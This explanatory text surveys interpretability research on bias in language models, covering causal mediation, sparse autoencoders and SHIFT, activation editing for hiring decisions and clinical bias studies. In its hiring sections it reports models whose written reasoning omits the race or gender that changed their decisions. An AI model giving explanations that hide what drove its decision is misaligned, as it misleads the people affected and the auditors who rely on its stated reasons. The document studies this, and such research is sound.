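The approach goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The study borrowed a method from medical research. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness, the method separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated each component of GPT-2 like the aspirin.

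After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through one component, they reran the nurse sentence with that component set to its value from the man sentence. The resulting change in the ratio is the component's indirect effect. Measuring this effect gives better evidence than finding that a component contains information about gender, because a network may contain information it never uses.

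In another test, the researchers changed "she" to "he" in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Intervening on only 10 of them had as much effect as intervening on all 144. If a bias is this concentrated, engineers might be able to remove it by switching off a few components. But Vig and colleagues designed their sentences to test for gender bias, so they located a bias they already suspected.

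### How a sparse autoencoder works

Attention heads and individual neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron that mattered in the biography task seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and also to capital letters and numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, many of which people can label. If x is the list of activations at one place in the model, then

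x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is the direction for one feature, and the matching f is how strongly that feature is present. The term b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part that the features do not reproduce.

To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model on a large amount of ordinary text and save its activations. An encoder turns each list of activations into one number per feature, and a decoder multiplies those numbers by their directions and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

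‖x − x̂‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. People or other language models label the features afterwards, based on the text that activates them.

In an invented example with two activations, x is (2.3, 1.5) and b is zero. A feature for women has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2, and a feature for nursing has direction (1, 0) and strength 1. All other features have strength zero. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives (1.2, 1.6) + (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6), which differs from x by an error of (0.1, −0.1).

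Marks and colleagues applied this to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They trained 19 autoencoders, each for a different place in the model and with 64 times as many features as there were activations at that place. The average number of features active at once ranged from 3 to 215 across the autoencoders.

### Estimating the effect of every feature

A biography has no matching partner like the nurse and man sentences, so Marks and colleagues measured what happens when they ablate a feature, which means switching it off, here by setting it to zero. The indirect effect is

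IE = m(with f set to 0) − m(original)

where m is the classifier's loss, −ln(probability of the correct label). A large positive value means that the classifier relied on the feature to get the answer right.

Measuring this exactly would require a separate run for each of more than 600,000 features. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects together from the gradient:

IE ≈ ∂m/∂f × (0 − f)

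Suppose the classifier's log-odds that someone is a nurse are 3, and the feature for women, at strength 2, contributes 2 of that. The probability of "nurse" is 95% and the loss is 0.05. Without the feature, the log-odds fall to 1 and the probability falls to 73%. The loss rises to 0.31, so the true indirect effect is 0.26. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is −0.047 at the starting point, which gives an estimate of −0.047 × (0 − 2) = 0.09. The estimate is much too low because the loss hardly changes while the classifier is confident.

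Averaging the gradient at ten points between 0 and 2 gives 0.29, which is closer. Integrated gradients applies the same idea to images. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was usually accurate but too low in some early parts of the network, so they used the averaged version.

### Reading 67 features and removing 55

The classifier averaged Pythia's activations over all the words in a biography and applied logistic regression to the result. Marks and colleagues found 67 features whose effects were large enough to be worth examining. For each one, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated the feature.

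One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". They removed it. They kept another that responded to nursing terms such as "RN". In total, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the logistic regression on the same biased biographies. The results on the balanced set were:

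| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
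| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data, so it shows what engineers could achieve if they had biographies of male nurses and female professors, which SHIFT does without. The concept bottleneck describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 job-related words that the researchers supplied, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For two other comparisons, the researchers used gender labels on balanced data, which SHIFT also does without, to choose the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to gender accuracy. They also planned to have a person choose neurons, but gave up because almost none made sense.

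The figures imply that the original classifier was correct for about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of male nurses and female professors. After SHIFT and retraining, these rates were about 95% and 91%, so removing the shortcut reduced accuracy somewhat for people who fit the stereotype.

Human judgement did as well as the gender labels on average, and better for the worst group. It is also encouraging that the classifier mostly did not relearn the shortcut during retraining from whatever gender information remained, even though using it would still have helped on the biased biographies. However, gender accuracy measures only the classifier's answers, and Pythia's activations may still contain plenty of information about gender.

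### Does the reader need to know the cue?

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT can remove unintended signals "even without knowing what those signals are in advance". This would be an advantage over the post hoc explanations that failed to reveal unknown cues in image classifiers, because SHIFT lists features whether or not anyone suspects that the classifier uses gender.

The reader still has to know which features are relevant to the job. This is easy for "née" and "RN", but if a feature responded to maternity wards, the reader would have to decide whether it was evidence of nursing or a proxy for being a woman. Readers of the pneumonia model had to make a similar judgment about the asthma term.

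The experiment also did not test whether someone unaware of the gender shortcut would notice it. Marks and colleagues planted the shortcut and judged the features themselves. An unaware reader might well have noticed it, because many of the 67 features simply detected gendered pronouns or names. But Marks and colleagues did not judge the oracle's features in the same way, so the study gives no rate of false alarms.

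Other people did rate how interpretable the features were. They gave the most influential features in this task an average of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons. However, these raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they were describing individual features, not looking for a fault.

### Deleting the gendered words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a 2025 critique, argues that the task is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. Without an autoencoder, this classifier reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. However, it used an earlier layer of Pythia than SHIFT did. On SHIFT's layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5% profession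 accuracy.

The critique also examines which of the 55 features mattered. Ten were in the embedding, the first stage of the network, which represents each word without its context. Ablating only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, not far below the 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 58.5%. SHIFT may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way of deleting words, and if so, it could fail where deleting words is not enough.

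*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also suggests that the professions are easy to recognise. It used pairs of professions from the same collection and mislabelled a quarter of the training biographies, because job vocabulary was so informative that gender would not otherwise have been a competitive cue.

An engineer can delete gendered words only if she already suspects that the classifier uses gender. The remaining argument for SHIFT is therefore that it might reveal a cue she didn't suspect, which she could then remove with less work by another method.

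### What the autoencoder misses

A reader can judge only the features that the autoencoder has found. The rest of the activations is left in an error term, which Marks and colleagues put at 1% to 15% of the variance, though their detailed figures include one layer where it is 17%. They keep this error in the network when they ablate features, because removing it would damage the model. Any gender information in the error also stays, and nobody can interpret it. We can't tell from the percentage how serious this is, because a small part of the variance could contain most of the gender information the classifier needs.

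In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested the effect of missing features by cutting each autoencoder from 32,768 features to 4,096 and repeating the biography experiment. After ablation, worst-group accuracy was only 48.6% and gender accuracy was 68.2%. After retraining, worst-group accuracy reached only 57.1% and gender accuracy was still 68.8%. If an autoencoder is missing features, much of a shortcut can remain even after someone removes the relevant features it does contain.

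Their remedy was to train the existing autoencoders further on specialised text, which they found by searching a large collection for material similar to five biographies. With the full number of features, this raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% afterwards. It helped much more with the reduced autoencoders, where worst-group accuracy reached 88.5% after retraining.

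Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to ablate using gender labels on balanced data rather than by interpreting the features. Their figures for the ordinary autoencoder are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained through human judgement. Some of the improvement before retraining may therefore come from the selection method.

### Automated tests and larger models

Other researchers have turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it, and *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version that also uses Amazon reviews. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar test to measure whether combining several autoencoders works better than using one. The score is

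(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, where 1 would match the oracle. In the last two of these studies, the software chooses features using a classifier trained to recognise the unwanted cue. These two studies therefore test how cleanly an autoencoder separates gender from profession, not whether it can help people find a cue they had not considered.

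Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the search faster in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a linear formula that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then ranks the features by weight, so it doesn't need to calculate gradients through the language model. On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, the search took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the manual reading, which both methods still require.

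Yin and colleagues also compared accuracy across models. The worst-group figures were:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |

On the larger models, the classifier performed poorly for some groups after ablation without retraining, although gender accuracy was close to 50%. The classifier had probably lost information about profession as well as gender, or its threshold no longer suited the altered activations. Retraining corrected most of this. On the largest model, however, the concept bottleneck, which needs only a list of job-related words, did as well as CircuitLasso.

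Yin and her co-authors manually picked out the features that correlated with gender, so they too knew what they were looking for. None of these follow-ups showed the features to anyone who had not been told about the cue.

### Discovering a concept and acting on it

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They cite two large evaluations with disappointing results. In one, researchers built classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. In the other, prompting a model to mention a concept worked better than amplifying the matching feature. In both cases, researchers had specified the concept beforehand, so simpler tools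 could use it.

Autoencoders have done better where researchers wanted a list of hypotheses. Peng and colleagues cite a study that used one to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage. The autoencoder's hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and people rated them more helpful.

They add that researchers can check a discovery without relying on the autoencoder. Once they notice that a concept predicts the outcome, they can label the texts for that concept directly and test the relationship. A misleading feature then wastes some time but need not affect the conclusion. For the biography classifier, researchers would use the features to notice gender, swap pronouns to confirm that the answers change, and delete gendered words to remove the shortcut.

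Peng and colleagues suggest using autoencoders in this way to audit language models that make hiring decisions, but they present this as future work. Their closest example of finding an unsuspected bias comes from the data developers use to teach chatbots which answers people prefer. An autoencoder helped researchers discover that people tended to choose toxic answers and reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

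## Race and gender inside large language models

Marks and colleagues knew about the gender shortcut in their biography classifier because they had planted it. Large language models also learn associations with race and gender from their training text, but nobody chooses these associations or knows beforehand which decisions they will affect. In two 2025 studies, researchers tried to reduce them by altering a model's activations. This worked for decisions about job applicants but mostly failed for questions about hospital patients.

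### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied the job applicants. Their method needs one direction for race and another for gender. TCAV trains a classifier to find a direction, but subtracting averages is simpler. The researchers run texts about two groups through the model, average the activations for each group at a given layer, and take the difference:

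d = r₊ − r₋

Here r₊ might be the average for texts about white people and r₋ the average for the same texts about Black people. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, so the difference d mostly reflects race. Karvonen and Marks then divide each component of d by its standard deviation, so that components that vary a lot for unrelated reasons don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction u. The projection of an activation v onto u, written ⟨v, u⟩, is a number that shows how far v lies along u.

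Affine concept editing sets this number to the midpoint between the two groups for every input:

b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the group averages along the direction are 3 and 1, so their midpoint, b, is 2. Suppose also that there are two activations and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A résumé that produces v = (2.5, 2.5) then has a projection of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The edit subtracts 1.5 times the direction, which leaves (1.6, 1.3), whose projection is 0.96 + 1.04 = 2. A résumé with a projection of 0.7 would move up to 2. The edit doesn't change the part of the activations at right angles to the direction.

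Setting every projection onto the direction to 0, which is called ablation, would also make the groups equal. But if the groups' average projections are 3 and 1, later layers rarely receive a value of 0 and may not handle it well. In early trials, ablation worked on the openly available models Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the newer Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks apply the edit at every layer and every position in the text. They took their directions from short AI-written scenarios and tested them on real résumés, so the edit could work only if the directions carried over to a different kind of text. The method requires someone to name the attribute first. It can help confirm and remove a racial bias, but an engineer who has thought only of race and gender will not learn from it that the model also penalises age.

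### Interviews at Meta and General Motors

Karvonen and Marks had models decide whether to interview candidates for jobs in information technology. They gave the models the same résumés with different names and pronouns, which suggested that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. They tested four open models, whose activations they could edit, and commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which they could test only from outside. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

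In simple prompts like those of earlier studies, the instructions worked, and the open models' racial gaps were below 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11, and across models and settings the gaps in interview rates reached 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but deleting it made little difference.

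The gaps were also hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's details, the commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, and came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

All of this evidence comes from outcome tests, so inspecting the models played no part in discovering the bias. Editing then reduced the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The researchers also measured the side effects, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of all candidates that each model would interview:

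| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate, simple prompts | Interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would close a 12-point gap and lift the average by 6 points, but this model's average rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone. An employer who used it would need to check who gets interviews as well as whether the groups get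 them at equal rates.

Editing also helped show whether models were inferring race when names were removed, which the outcome tests had left open. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The models might have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as prestige. Editing along the race direction removed most of the gap, even though that direction came from scenarios that had nothing to do with these colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race, and it shows why hiding names may not be enough.

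### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading that reasoning can fail to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of the commercial models in settings where the models' decisions were biased, using both keywords and GPT-4o as a reader, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and the reasoning never mentioned either.

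In one case, the candidate had an electrical engineering degree and long experience in military IT. The model gave the candidate an interview under the name Tamika Williams because the skills were transferable, but rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, partly for having little experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, so an auditor would notice the problem only by comparing them.

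Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences on a model's decisions that its written reasoning doesn't mention. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests characteristics that might affect decisions. For each characteristic, software writes versions of many applications with and without it, and submits both to the model under test. If the characteristic changes decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, another model checks whether the written reasoning cites it. The software reports a hidden bias only if the reasoning cites the characteristic in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

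Arcuschin and colleagues used this method on the résumés from the hiring study and found hidden gender gaps in five of seven models, all favouring women, and hidden racial gaps in five, all favouring Black candidates. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points. They also found effects that earlier researchers had not looked for. One model preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job didn't require it, and two preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

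They checked the method on 80 cases in which they instructed a model to be biased and either to hide the bias or to state it in its reasoning. The software flagged 85% of the hidden biases and, correctly, none of the stated ones. It can miss a bias if the first model never suggests the relevant characteristic. Still, it found unsuspected influences using only an outcome test. The follow-ups to SHIFT had not attempted to find such influences with autoencoder features.

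Models sometimes mention demographics in their reasoning, as they did for many of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, mentioned one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok sometimes counted diversity in an applicant's favour, while in lending it noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant. A mention shows that the model has picked up on race, but auditors still need an outcome test to find out whether race changed the decision.

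### A feature for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, the method behind SHIFT, to two versions of Google's Gemma-2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and trained a simple classifier on the autoencoder's features to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the classifier had to rely largely on indirect signs.

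In both models, the most predictive feature responded to terms such as "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Ahsan and Wallace found that the passages that activated it most also mentioned cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and a fight with the police. They had set out to look for race, but the autoencoder picked up the associations with cocaine and prison without their specifying them. A feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI, had similar associations.

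Interpreting features depends on good labels, and the existing labels were based on general text. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements in the hospital notes. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels based on clinical text.

To test whether the feature affected the models' answers, the researchers strengthened it, gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models also began to describe most of the patients as Black, as the researchers had intended, but never gave race as a reason for the risk. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 percentage point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the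 larger one.

These figures probably overstate the effect of race alone. The feature also represents violence and prison, so strengthening it may have directly made patients seem dangerous. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect, because the features for Black patients came from the models' middle layers and those for white patients came from later ones. The only white features that Ahsan and Wallace found in the middle layers responded to any use of the word "white", including in "white blood cell".

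They then tried to reduce bias by setting features to zero. In the first test, the models invented a short description of a patient with a given condition. The share of invented patients who were Black was:

| Condition | Unaltered model | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
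| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. In a second, more realistic set of tests, the models read notes about actual patients and judged whether each patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a case and decided whether to offer pain medication. Only the patient's stated race, or race and name, differed between versions of a note or case.

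In four of the five combinations of task and model, the log-odds of "yes" were higher for Black patients, by 0.15 to 0.51. If the probability for a white patient were 50%, these gaps would make it about 54% to 62% for a Black patient. In the fifth, the larger model was less likely to offer pain medication to Black patients. This time Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature whose label concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and did not change in the other three. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five combinations. For cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, and "yes" became more likely for white patients than for Black patients.

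### Why editing worked in one study and not the other

The amount of detail in the prompts may explain why the results for prompts differ. In the hiring study, instructions against bias worked in simple prompts but failed once the researchers added details about a company. The clinical prompts were like the simple hiring prompts in that they contained little beyond a note or case and a question. The same instructions might fail in a hospital system that adds pages of local policy to the prompt, but Ahsan and Wallace did not test this.

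The difference between the internal methods is harder to explain. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that realistic notes mix race with clinical concepts, so a few features no longer capture race. They add that if someone must work out whether each clinical feature is a proxy for race, the autoencoder has not served its purpose.

Some independent evidence suggests that models represent race in many places. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons related to race and ethnicity in three open models. Some corresponded to explicit labels, and others to countries, languages, surnames or terms connected with slavery and colonialism. In hospital notes, explicit mentions of Black patients were associated with words such as "African", while indirect ones, such as a patient's language, were associated with places such as Haiti. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field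 by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites healthcare research in which racial information was spread more widely across layers than information about gender.

Hu and colleagues also tried changing the neurons. They asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect cues, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons for explicit racial terms stopped the models from repeating their most common mistake. Doing the same to neurons for countries and languages was less effective, even where those neurons had been more active. Stronger changes also did damage, and at the highest setting one model answered "unknown" for 63% of the cases.

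The hiring study reduced racial gaps by editing a single direction in each layer, so scattered information cannot be the whole explanation. The direction comes from the full difference between the groups' average activations and can therefore combine small contributions from many features. Karvonen and Marks also edited every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace altered one. Ahsan and Wallace's removal worked no better when they extended it to five layers, so the number of layers may matter less than what is removed from each.

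The way they chose the features is another likely reason. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, searched Gemma-2-9B for the features that most influenced stereotyped answers about jobs. These mostly responded to formal language and technical terms, not to race or gender. If the clinical models work similarly, selecting features by their labels would leave the most influential ones in place. SHIFT would have the same problem, because someone checking for racial bias might see no reason to remove a feature for formal writing.

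The studies also used models of different sizes and measured different things, so no single explanation is certain. A useful next test would be to apply affine concept editing to the clinical notes. If it closed the gaps, the problem would lie more with the chosen features than with the medical setting.

### Removing bias but keeping knowledge

A model without information about race or gender would be worse at some legitimate tasks. Translation requires knowing which names are usually women's, and some diseases are more common in some groups. Ahsan and Wallace therefore tried to remove race's influence on the models only where it was irrelevant.

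Shan and Mueller tested whether the two can be separated. They had Gemma-2-9B match names to a race or gender, which requires real knowledge, and match 41 occupations to a race or gender, which invites stereotypes. They measured the stereotypes by how far the model's answers were from an even split:

KL = Σ P(c) ln[P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of answers that name group c, and R(c) is the share under an even split. If the model called nurses female 90% of the time, the result would be 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, compared with 0 for an even split.

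They chose features to remove in two main ways. One selected the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, and the other selected those whose activity correlated most with a demographic group. They also tried removing only the features that both methods selected. Some of the results were:

| Features removed | Change in job stereotypes | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
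| Gender, chosen by effect | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, chosen by effect | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, chosen by both methods | up to more than +95% | little change |
| Race, chosen by correlation on the job task | little change | −14.5% |

Shan and Mueller conclude that gender bias can be separated more cleanly from knowledge of gender than racial bias can from knowledge of race. That may be true, but removing the gender features left the answers for nearly all occupations unchanged, so the side effects may have been small partly because the intervention was small. Removing the race features had a larger and more uneven effect, making the answers more balanced for engineers and developers but less balanced for janitors and carpenters.

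The best method also depended on the attribute. When the model matched occupations to levels of education, Shan and Mueller compared its answers with American labour statistics instead of an even split. Removing features chosen by correlation brought the answers 30.7% closer to the statistics, but removing features chosen by effect moved them 75.5% further away, because the model started to answer "Bachelor's" for too many occupations. A method tested only on gender could therefore make another bias much worse.

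Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, had a similar problem when they switched off individual neurons. They gave three small models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and found the neurons whose activity changed most between the two. Zeroing as many as 40 of them in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.49% of its performance on general tests, but bias fell in some cases and rose in others.

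The method measured how strongly each neuron responded but ignored the direction of its effect. Suppose two neurons respond strongly to the changed word, but one raises the score of a stereotyped answer by 3 and the other lowers it by 2. Removing both reduces the bias by 1, but removing only the second increases it by 2. Martra and colleagues plan to account for direction in future work. They also conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable parts of the network, but the evidence for this is weak, because deleting 0.03% of a network's neurons may do little harm whichever ones they are.

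The hiring study did not test whether models kept their knowledge of demographics, and MMLU is not designed to measure it. Any loss of that knowledge would matter less if engineers apply the edit while the model runs, since an employer could switch it on for screening résumés and leave it off for translation.

### Newer models and other decisions

These attempts to alter models from the inside all used models released in 2024 or 2025. Outcome tests suggest that some gaps have shrunk in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured gender gaps in résumé screening for 13 models. The largest gap was 5.8 percentage points, in Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. The gap was below 0.7 points in the four models released in 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.1), and for GPT-5.4-mini it was indistinguishable from zero.

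A model can show a small gap in one test and a larger gap in another. The same comparison found almost no gender gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Karvonen and Marks found that an earlier version of that model favoured women once the prompt included details about Meta. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that it favoured women by about 3 points.

The direction of a bias can depend on the decision as well. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model's estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for men. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test with identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three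 out of four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but of only one when they acted as senior experts. An employer who edits a model to equalise interview rates would therefore need to test its salary estimates separately.

Changing the input is sometimes enough to reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese job applications and found that they favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender didn't help any of them, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the effect. Removing names is much easier than editing activations and also works on commercial models, although the college experiment suggests that it would fail where other details reveal the same information.

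Inspection may have a clearer advantage when a model has a bias that has not yet affected its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes models that received a question and a statement about the user's background. The user's race and gender affected an expertise score but hardly changed the reading level of the answers. The researchers conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the associations a model has learned. These associations may be harmless if they never affect an answer, but the hiring study shows that a model can seem fair in a simple test and become biased when the prompt changes.

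Karvonen and Marks explored whether they could get advance warning of this by using autoencoder features to look inside models that seemed unbiased in simple tests. Models with more influential features for race and gender tended to show larger gaps when later given realistic prompts. But the researchers warn that this pattern might be due to chance, because they had only a few models and many possible ways to analyse them. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

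## The argument that transparent models are easier to maintain

Karvonen and Marks narrowed racial gaps in hiring decisions by editing activations, but the edit also seems to have made one model more lenient towards every candidate. Engineers risk side effects like this whenever they change a model, whether to remove a bias or to keep up with drift. Advocates of transparent models think the risk is smaller if people can read what they are changing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

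1. To keep a model working, people have to diagnose its faults, change it without side effects and check that the change worked.
2. Being able to read the model makes each of these tasks easier.
3. Therefore, a transparent model costs less to keep working than an opaque one.

Few people would dispute the first premise, which closely follows the software standard's definition of maintainability. Most of the disagreement is about the second. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that transparent models are not worse in some other way, such as by making poorer predictions or taking longer to build.

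### Technical debt and entanglement

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an influential paper by the Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), describes machine learning systems as fairly quick and cheap to develop but difficult and expensive to maintain. It borrows the term "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Machine learning systems accumulate the same kinds of debt as other software, plus some of their own.

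One source of debt is entanglement. If the values of one input change, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. Adding or removing an input, changing a training setting, or sampling the data differently can have the same effect. Sculley and his co-authors call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If only one of two correlated inputs affects the outcome, many training methods credit both equally or pick the wrong one, and the model's predictions get worse when the correlation changes.

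The paper warns against accepting a massive increase in complexity for a tiny gain in accuracy, but it doesn't recommend readable models. It also suggests questions for judging how much technical debt a system has, including how precisely a team can measure the effect of a change and how quickly new members can get up to speed. A readable model would plausibly do well on both. But entanglement comes from training, so it affects the weights of both linear models and neural networks.

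### Why reading the model should help

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for the second premise. Rudin argues that a complicated model may have a flaw nobody knows about because the model is hard to troubleshoot. Adding a post hoc explanation leaves the team with two models to troubleshoot. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, an engineer investigating a strange refusal can't be sure whether the fault is in the model or the explanation.

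Rudin also points to typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. A list of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same Florida data. With the same error rate, only 3% of its forms would contain a mistake, and a defendant could check the result by hand. However, the reduction in forms with mistakes comes from using fewer inputs, so an opaque model with three inputs would have the same benefit.

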